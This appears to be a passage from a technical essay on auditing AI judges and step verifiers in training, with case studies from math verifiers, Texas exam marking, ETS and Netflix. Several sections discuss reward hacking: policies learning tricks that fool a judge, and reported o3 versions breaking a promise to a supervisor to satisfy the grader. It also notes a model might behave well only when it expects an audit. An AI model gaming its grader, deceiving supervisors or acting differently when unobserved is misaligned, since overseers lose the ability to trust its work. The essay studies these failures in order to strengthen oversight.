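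3. The consistency score is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If four of ten runs name step 3, three name step 5 and three find no error, the score is 0.4.
4. Experts label a batch of solutions. The least consistent cases make up 80% of it, and the other 20% are a random draw from the consistent ones, as a guard against overconfidence.
5. The verifier trains on the new labels, and the cycle starts again.

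A solution counted as uncertain if its score was below 0.25 in the first stage or below 0.5 in the second. The score also falls when the runs agree that there is an error but disagree about where it is. If ten runs each name a different step, the score is 0.1.

The verifier first trained on written checks, some its own and some from other models, that had reached the same answer as the experts. It then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward was −1 if it was wrong about whether the solution contained an error. If it was right, the reward was at most 1 and decreased with the distance between the step it identified as the first error and the true first error.

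Three experts independently read each solution alongside a reference solution. The team kept a label only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two found errors within two steps of each other. It collected more than 40,000 labelled solutions, which required at least 120,000 expert readings. Even at five minutes each, those would take 10,000 hours.

This rule removes many careless labels, but it handles subtle flaws badly. Suppose each expert has a one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw. At least two will notice it 26% of the time. Exactly one will notice it 44% of the time, and the team then drops the solution. In the remaining 30% of cases, nobody notices it, and the flawed solution enters the training data as correct.

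The team held back about 2,200 solutions as a benchmark, OPV-Bench, of which half contain an error. These are the results without reference answers:

| Verifier | Right about whether there is an error | Also right about the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (32 billion parameters) | 69.4% | 61.7% |
| After the first stage | 69.8% | 60.9% |
| After the second stage | 77.6% | 64.4% |
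| Final verifier | 83.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model | 75.2% | 61.0% |

The verifier improved very little in the first stage but a lot in the later ones. On ProcessBench, an older benchmark with more obvious errors, the final verifier scored 95.8% on the easier measure, slightly below gpt-oss-120b's 96.2%. Part of the verifier's lead on OPV-Bench may come from learning the experts' conventions, such as tolerating a gap that two or three sentences could fill. OPV-Bench also contains few cases on which people disagree. All three experts agreed on every solution in its undergraduate part, which makes up more than half of the benchmark.

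Wu and colleagues' results show that 40,000 expert labels can greatly improve a verifier. They compare their verifier with other models and with its own earlier stages, but not with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels, so the results don't show how many labels the selection rule saved.

They also used the verifier to search for unsound reasoning in a public training set where a program had checked only the final answers. It flagged 53,700 of 674,000 solutions. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed with the verifier on 44, so about 7% of the whole set had unsound reasoning that the verifier could detect. With only 50 reviews, the figure could be from 6.1% to 7.5%. The estimate also excludes every error the verifier missed, because the experts reviewed none of the solutions it had passed.

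### When most of the labels are doubtful cases

The same research group found a side effect of choosing doubtful cases. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier for university-level proofs on about 2,000 labels from experts with PhD-level training, again choosing proofs on which repeated verdicts differed. They tested each stage on 94 other proofs:

| Stage | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
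|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained to match the experts' verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With extra expert labels on doubtful proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if all eight runs accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Most of the doubtful proofs contained errors, so the extra labels made the verifier reject more proofs, including valid ones. To balance the labels, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. PRM800K has a similar imbalance, since only 13% of the solutions in its main phase reached the right answer.

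Strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not people, checked the repaired proofs. On Kong and colleagues' benchmark of 888 proofs, those two models accepted 27% and 29% of the invalid ones. Some of the training examples labeled valid therefore probably contain errors that both models miss and that the new verifier has learned to accept. Experts could review a small random sample to estimate how many examples contain such errors.

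*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing uncertain cases for labelling with choosing at random. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, labelled the training steps instead of people. The system, ActPRM, has up to 32 output layers on one shared network, each of which estimates the chance that a step is correct. In the best setting, it requested labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average estimate was between 5% and 95% or the estimates had a standard deviation above 0.005. With half the labels, it matched a verifier trained on all 100,000 solutions, and it beat random selection at the same budget by 3.3 percentage points on ProcessBench, which has human labels.

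Uncertainty was a poor guide to which cases people should label in the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Lail. ActPRM may have done better because it uses the labels to correct the uncertain model, whereas those experiments used them to estimate human opinion. But the savings reported for ActPRM and PRM800K both come from experiments in which a model supplied the labels. The savings could be smaller with people, because human labels are less reliable on the cases that judges find difficult.

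### Ending human annotation

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used expert labels at first to train the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, then stopped using them. Experts scored a random sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ was its score and $s$ was the expert's.

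A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and justifying it with errors that weren't there. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's written criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average grade from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier also gave the grades in this average, the increase shows that the verifier learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier grades higher, but experts might not see as large an improvement.

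The team then trained a policy on the verifier's scores. As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and labelling new proofs by hand took longer. The team replaced this work with an automatic rule. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem:

- If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
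- If no analysis finds a problem that holds up, the proof gets a 1.
- In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training rounds, so the team presumably discarded the unresolved proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgments in quality checks. They do not give the agreement rate, the number of proofs checked, or a breakdown of errors into false acceptances and false rejections, so although their claim may be right, readers cannot calculate from the paper how many flawed proofs received a 1.

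The missing figure is important because the meta-verifier guards only against false rejections. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. The only protection against false acceptances is repetition. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw and the analyses err independently, all 64 will miss it only 4% of the time. If the verifier can't recognise that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it every time. The flawed proof then gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label.

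Mathematicians graded the final system's best proofs and gave full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. These results show that the verifier helped produce good proofs, but the graded proofs were the best from a large search, so the grades are weak evidence of how often the verifier accepted bad proofs during training.

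*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a small comparison of that kind. It adopted most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design and trained on proofs and verdicts written by models. At the 2026 Olympiad, official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of models after the contest. Four problems with full marks account for 28 of the points, so the difference comes from the other two, where the models credited about four points and the official graders gave two. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot shared by the verifier and the jury. Two problems are thin evidence, but the result fits the correlated errors that other researchers found in panels of judges. *LeanPRM* (2026), another recent verifier, relies less on model opinion because it grounds its step labels in Lean, a program that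 checks formal proofs, though it still grades proofs written in ordinary language.

### Why old audits go stale

Audits, like calibration sets, go out of date because training produces more of the bad steps that the judge accepts.

Besides individual tricks, the policy may also learn to follow whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

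Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to complete the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations, and the researchers don't know why. None of the tests involved a judge of mathematical steps, and the results don't cover the safety-trained o3 that OpenAI released.

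If step judges have the same effect, an audit early in a run may cover a policy that hardly responds to the judge, while the later policy aims for the judge's approval. The later policy might also reason more carefully on cases it expects people to read. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason to keep auditing until the run ends and to choose cases at random after the policy has written its reasoning, as in Christiano's scheme.

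### Audits as a correction to the reward

Fresh audits can do more than measure the judge. They can correct the policy's reward, using the same weighting that corrects an estimate of the error rate. With $J$ and $H$ again standing for the judge's verdict and the human one, $\pi$ for the audit probability, and $A$ equal to 1 for an audited step and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

$$R = J + \frac{A}{\pi}(H-J).$$

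With an audit rate of 1%, a false acceptance earns 1 if nobody audits it and $1-100 = -99$ if somebody does. The average is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, which is what a human grader would have given. If the team only replaced the judge's verdict with the human one on audited steps, the false acceptance would still earn 0.99 on average.

The correction adds a lot of noise. For each step on which the judge and the person disagree, it adds a variance of $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which grows roughly as one over the audit rate. In the running example, they disagree on 8% of steps and people approve 90%, so purely human rewards would have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total with the correction is

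$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = 0.09 + 0.08\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

| Audit rate | Reward for an audited false acceptance | Variance compared with purely human rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | −1 | 1.9 |
| 10% | −9 | 9 |
| 1% | −99 | 89 |
| 0.5% | −199 | 178 |

If training noise grows in proportion to this variance, the policy needs 89 times as many steps at a 1% audit rate to learn as reliably as it would from human rewards. People would review 1% of those steps, which is 89% of the number they would review without a judge, so the correction saves only 11% of the human work. The saving is small for the same reason that adding the full human–judge gap barely improved the estimate of the approval rate. A judge that disagreed with people on 1% of steps would cut the human work by almost 90%.

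Common training methods can also undo the correction. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In the formula given by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the policy writes several solutions to a problem, and each one's reward becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a group has 16 solutions, each with a single reward. Eight use a trick that the judge wrongly accepts, and eight are honest attempts that fail and are rejected. Without audits, each trick scores +1 and each failure −1. At an audit rate of 1%, 92% of such groups have no audited trick. When one trick is audited, its reward of −99 raises the standard deviation to about 24, so it scores only −3.9 and the other seven tricks still score slightly above zero. Averaged over all groups, a trick scores about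 +0.9, almost as much as without audits. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the correction unbiased, but training would then have to handle the full −99.

Timing is another difficulty. Moshkov and colleagues used 2,048 solutions for each update and discarded any that were more than four updates old. Auditing 1% of the solutions would mean checking about 20 proofs per update. At the pace in Dekoninck and colleagues' study, at most 22 minutes a proof, this would take up to seven and a half hours of expert work. Unless many experts worked in parallel, the run would have to wait for them or go without the correction.

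### Audits as a deterrent

Economists who study tax evasion and other offences ask a related question: how large must a penalty be, given the chance of getting caught? Let $g$ be what a policy gains when a bad step fools the judge, compared with writing an honest step that earns less. Let $q$ be the chance that an audit catches the bad step, and $P$ the penalty if it does. Fooling the judge doesn't pay if

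$$(1-q)\,g < qP, \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{1-q}{q}\,g.$$

At an audit rate of 1% with perfect reviewers, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain. The corrected reward sets the penalty at exactly 99 times the gain, which is the break-even point. If reviewers recognise only 60% of bad steps, the chance of getting caught falls to 0.6% and the penalty must exceed about 166 times the gain.

Penalties that large also lower the average reward for good steps. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good steps, a good step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an undeserved penalty of 166$g$, an average loss of about 0.017$g$. At a wrongful rejection rate of 5%, the average loss is 0.083$g$. An honest mistake that the judge accepts brings the same penalty as a deliberate trick, so the policy might learn to avoid difficult steps.

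The economic argument also depends on the offender knowing the odds of an audit, but a policy in training learns mostly from the rewards it receives. At a 1% audit rate, it has an even chance of using a trick 69 times before the first audit, with a reward each time, and by then the trick may be a habit. A model that reasons about its grader could respond sooner if it believes that people audit its work. The late version of o3 broke its promise far less often after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. Nobody seems to have tested whether believing in occasional human audits has a similar effect on reasoning steps. A model that behaves well because it expects an audit may also stop when it doesn't expect one.

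The penalty can be much smaller if, after reviewers catch a trick even once, the team regrades every similar step and withdraws the rewards for all the bad ones. Suppose the policy uses the same trick 300 times in a week, and the team holds back the week's rewards until the audit is complete. With a 1% audit rate and reviewers who recognise the trick 60% of the time, the chance of catching it at least once is $1-0.994^{300}$, or 84%. Beyond the loss of the reward, the penalty for each use then only has to exceed 0.2$g$ instead of 166$g$.

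This works only if the team can find the similar steps. It also assumes that reviewers miss the trick independently. If a trick exploits something none of the reviewers know, the chance of catching it is zero, and neither a higher audit rate nor a larger penalty will deter it.

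## Audits in practice: exam marking, product monitoring and published evaluations

Machines were marking written exam answers before language models began to grade one another's reasoning. These marking engines grade students' writing rather than reasoning steps, and they are much narrower than today's AI judges. But the schemes for checking them have the same parts as those for checking AI judges, and they have run on millions of real cases.

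### How Texas checks its marking engine

Texas has used software to mark most written answers in its STAAR school exams since December 2023. The software is trained to reproduce the scores that people gave to earlier answers. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) promised that people would re-mark at least a quarter of the answers, and that their scores would replace the engine's. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing exams, shows how the state divided that work among 9.69 million answers:

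| Why a person marked the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Engine had low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Answer or score looked unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

A second model, trained on human-marked answers, produces the confidence score by predicting whether the engine's score will match a person's. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence go to human markers. The actual share sent to them was higher because the state retrained the engine on that spring's answers, and the old and new versions each flagged their own lowest tenth.

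Before they start, markers must pass a test on answers with agreed scores, and they don't see the engine's score. A second person re-marks a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays. An expert settles any disagreement on a short answer and any gap of more than one point on an essay. The spring exams took roughly four million human readings, including these second readings.

The confidence score was a useful signal. These are the average rates of exact agreement on the 16 short-answer questions:

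| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Engine and final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |

The low-confidence answers were somewhat harder for people to mark and much harder for the engine. By these figures, they made up about a sixth of the short answers but accounted for roughly two-fifths of the engine's disagreements with people. A person would have given a different score to about one in ten of the answers that the engine marked alone. Two people would also disagree on some of those answers, so this figure is not an error rate.

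A random sample of over 900,000 is far larger than an overall estimate needs, but the state also uses it to retrain the engine and check each question separately. Each question had at least about 30,000 random checks, enough to measure agreement to within about half a point. The sample was also large enough to compare groups of students. Under the state's standard, the engine's agreement with people can be at most 5.25 points below the agreement between two people. The engine missed the state's standards on one question for boys and on one for students still learning English.

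However, the random check left out essays that the engine automatically scored zero, and nobody reviewed them. These were essays of eight words or fewer, essays mostly copied from the exam paper and a few other kinds. They made up 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those in third grade. Most of the zeros were presumably deserved, but because these essays had no chance of being audited, no weighting of the other checks can show how many were not. In 2023, the agency wrote that the engine flags very short and copied answers, among others, and that flagged answers go to people. In spring 2024, only three of the nine flags sent an answer to a person.

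One of those three, the flag for unfamiliar vocabulary, hardly ever changed a score. Experts gave a zero to at least 97% of the answers flagged this way, and the Texas Education Agency suggested that it might stop sending them to people. Continuing to check a small random share would avoid leaving another group of answers without human review.

### What disputed scores reveal

Districts and parents in Texas can ask for a person to re-mark an exam. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that about 21,600 requests from one school year had led to nearly 6,200 changes by July 2025. Dallas sent 5,420 exams, and 35% received higher scores, compared with about 43% the year before. In Arlington, 25% of the re-marked exams for grades 3 to 8 had gained points by August, according to the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams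 lead Arlington ISD to appeal*. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 Arlington schools received higher scores that December.

These figures are compatible with those from the random sample, though they look much worse. Districts choose which exams to send and pay $50 for each one whose score stays the same, so they have reason to pick likely mistakes. Scores also can't go down, so ordinary disagreement between markers shows up only as gains. Suppose a second marker disagrees with the first on 30% of exams, scoring half of those higher and half lower. Then 15% of randomly chosen exams would gain points even if the first marking was as good as the second. Also, people, not the engine, had originally marked some of the disputed answers.

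Ordinary disagreement can't explain the third-grade results, though. Of about 450 third-grade exams from Dallas, 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade exams sent for re-marking gained points. The automatic zeros may be a cause, since they were most common in that grade in 2024, but the published figures can't confirm this.

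In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the machine marking. The court reasoned that re-marking shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which of them was right. An expert who marked the exams whose scores changed, without seeing either score, could help determine which was right. To find out how common mistakes are, the state would need to re-mark a random sample of exams and record decreases as well as increases.

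Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes a later review that corrected scores on answers the engine doesn't mark, which consist of a typed number, word or short phrase. Content experts can decide, for example, that "ferst" should count when the correct answer is "first". The review gave about 27,200 students extra credit, or 1.7% of the exams reviewed, and nine schools and five districts received better ratings.

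That review covered more than 1.6 million exams, whereas a request for re-marking helps only the students whose exams are submitted. The principal of a Dallas high school with mostly low-income students doubted that many parents there would risk $50 on a second opinion. An audit that relies on complaints may miss mistakes that affect people who are unlikely to complain. In AI training, nobody complains when a judge accepts a bad step, because the policy benefits from the mistake.

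### When a person marks every essay

The testing organisation ETS took a more expensive approach to the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. Under its check-score system, a person marked every essay and a program called e-rater also scored it as a check. If the two scores were close, the human score stood. If not, a second person marked the essay, so the final score always came from people.

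In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the program to simulate training it on a weaker group of test takers. The need for extra human marking rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement in the final writing scores also rose, presumably because more essays got a second human reading. Under this system, a biased machine creates more work for human markers but doesn't directly change anyone's score.

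Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the human and machine scores instead. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from a test-preparation company, describes such a rule. The student gets the average of the two scores if they closely agree, and the average of two human scores if they don't. Under this rule, if the machine marks one group half a point too low and half a point still counts as close, each student in that group loses a quarter of a point on the essay. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found notable differences between average machine and human scores for some demographic groups.

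Both systems need a human verdict on every case, so a team whose judge grades 100,000 steps a week could use them only for a few important verdicts. The choice between them also arises in smaller audits. The judge's bias affects the result less if its verdict only decides whether to call a second reviewer than if the team averages that verdict with the human one.

### A weekly sample at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with far less human review. Netflix tested short messages that explain why it recommends a title, for example because it resembles a film the member has watched. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, and three AI judges each checked one requirement. If a message failed, the writing model rewrote it using the judge's reason, up to three times.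 The system dropped messages that still failed.

People reviewed about 300 messages a week, which is an audit rate of 0.1% if the weekly total was 300,000. The sample included messages that had passed without revision, passed after revision or failed, and was weighted towards newer titles, where the researchers expected drift to appear first. At least three people rated each message, making at least 900 ratings a week, and the majority verdict served as the human standard.

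The team measured how many bad messages the judge rejected, how many good ones it accepted, and how often it rejected bad messages for the same reason as people. It scored each human rater against the majority in the same way. For each measure $M$, the judge $J$ had to meet a standard based on the human raters $H$:

$$M(J) \ge \operatorname{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\operatorname{sd}(M(H)).$$

If the raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad messages, their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge has to catch at least 80%, two standard deviations below the average. This threshold falls when raters disagree more, which avoids penalising the judge for a difficult sample, but it also falls when a rater is careless. If the three raters catch 95%, 80% and 65%, the judge needs to catch only 50%. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent that, and planted errors could help distinguish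 difficult cases from careless raters.

The judge met the standard on every measure throughout the five-week test, so the team never had to retune it for drift. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the samples were small. If 60 of the 300 messages in a week were bad, the estimated share of bad messages that the judge caught would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The fixed sampling plan makes the weeks comparable, but because it favours new titles, the raw results don't give the error rate for all messages.

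The reviewers also found problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures. In some borderline cases, the right verdict depended on how confidently the message was worded. Some comparisons of stand-up specials relied on shared tags even though the shows came from very different cultural contexts. Other messages met every requirement but were confusing. Agreement can stay high in these cases because the raters and the judge follow the same guidelines. When a problem recurs, Kong and colleagues have experts revise the guidelines, then retune the judge to match.

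A person inspecting the code and results also found a serious mistake in an AI agent's brain-imaging analysis that the automated review had missed (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*). The agent was testing whether schizophrenia patients differ from healthy people more in one type of brain connection than in another. It counted every statistically significant result as support for the hypothesis, including those in the opposite direction. Support had looked nearly universal, but after the correction only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The team then added an automatic check that the direction of a result matches the hypothesis.

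### One-off audits of published results

Researchers who use an AI judge to score a benchmark often have people check a sample of its verdicts once. This audit can be informative, but the agreement rate depends heavily on how they chose the sample.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, tested AI agents on long series of data-analysis questions. The judge compared each final answer with a reference answer, and did not grade the reasoning. Three people then checked 150 verdicts each without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with the judge on 419 of the 450 answers, or 93.1%. The paper describes the sample as 225 accepted and 225 rejected answers, but its table of results has 229 and 221:

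| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge rejects | 9 | 212 | 221 |

About 10% of the accepted answers were therefore wrong (22 of 229, or 22 of 225 by the paper's description), compared with 4% of rejections. Sampling accepted and rejected answers equally shows both kinds of mistake well, but the overall error rate must then be weighted by how often the judge accepts answers in the full set. The judge gave the benchmark's five agents an average score of 41%. With that weighting, about 6.3% of its verdicts were wrong, close to the raw 6.9%. By human standards, the average score would be 39.5%, about 1.5 points lower.

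The small change is a matter of luck, because the judge happened to accept not far from half of all answers. Suppose an audit of the running example's judge, which accepts 90% of steps, used a balanced sample and found exactly the same numbers:

| | Unweighted sample | Weighted, judge accepts 41% | Weighted, judge accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are wrong | 6.9% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Share of bad cases that the judge accepts | 9.4% | 6.5% | 47% |
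| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

In the last column, the judge accepts nearly half of all bad steps, although the unweighted table suggests fewer than one in ten. The judge accepts most steps, so a 10% error rate among those produces many false acceptances relative to the few bad steps in the rejected group.

Even the weighted figures for the benchmark are approximate. The sample contained 75 answers from each of six subjects, although one subject had 19 tasks and another only three, so a full correction would also need weights for subjects. It included only 90 answers from each agent, too few to show whether the judge favoured any of them. Such a bias could affect the ranking, since the second- and third-placed agents were less than two points apart. Only one person checked each answer, so the audit can't show how often people would disagree with each other.

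*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) avoided some of these problems. It tests whether AI models refuse to help with research misconduct, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. Three people independently checked 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five request wordings. The full benchmark also has equal numbers of each wording, so the overall result doesn't need reweighting by wording. GPT-5.5 matched the majority human label on 90.8% of the 997 responses with valid human labels.

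Agreement was below average on "covert" requests, which disguise misconduct as ordinary research advice. GPT-5.5 agreed with people on only 77.7% of responses to these requests, compared with 99.0% of responses to legitimate ones. People also found the responses to covert requests difficult, and all three people gave the same verdict on only 77.2% of them. Agreement rates don't show whether the judge mistook refusals for help or the reverse, so they can't be used to correct the benchmark's refusal rates.

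The two judges agreed with each other on 92.4% of the covert responses, but each matched the human majority on only about 77%. Researchers who had compared only the judges would have greatly overestimated their accuracy on these responses. The two models came from different companies but still shared errors, as judges in larger panels did.

Papers should report audits of a judge used in training in at least as much detail, because its mistakes also affect the model being trained. A table like the one for the data-analysis benchmark, with the sampling method and the judge's overall acceptance rate, would supply the figures missing from the DeepSeekMath-V2 paper.

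### What a different audit rate would have caught

None of these audits has a comparison group with a different audit rate, so it's hard to say whether the organisations checked too much or too little. Texas could answer part of the question with data it already has. Its random sample includes answers at every level of confidence, so the state could count how many disagreements it would have caught by sending the least confident 5% or 20% of answers to people, instead of 10%. Outsiders can't do this because the technical report gives only averages for the random and low-confidence groups.

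Even a full breakdown wouldn't show the indirect effects of checking less. For example, the engine would have fewer recent answers to learn from, and markers might become less careful if colleagues re-marked their work less often.

Netflix ran a large controlled experiment comparing members who saw explanations with members who saw none. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles and found something to play in 0.3% more sessions. All the explanations came from the same audited system, so these gains can't be credited to the weekly reviews. Fewer than 300 reviews might have been enough, or more might have found a fault that these missed.

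To test directly whether more auditing improves a policy in training, researchers could start two runs from the same model and audit them at different rates, using the same rule for handling failed checks. At the end, experts would grade equally large random samples of steps from both runs, without knowing which run each step came from. Comparing these samples would show whether the extra audits had reduced the share of bad steps, and by how much for each hour of review. The number of errors found during training would be a poor measure, because auditors would probably find more errors in the run they checked more often, even if its policy made fewer. Repeating both runs several times would help separate the effect of auditing from ordinary variation in training.
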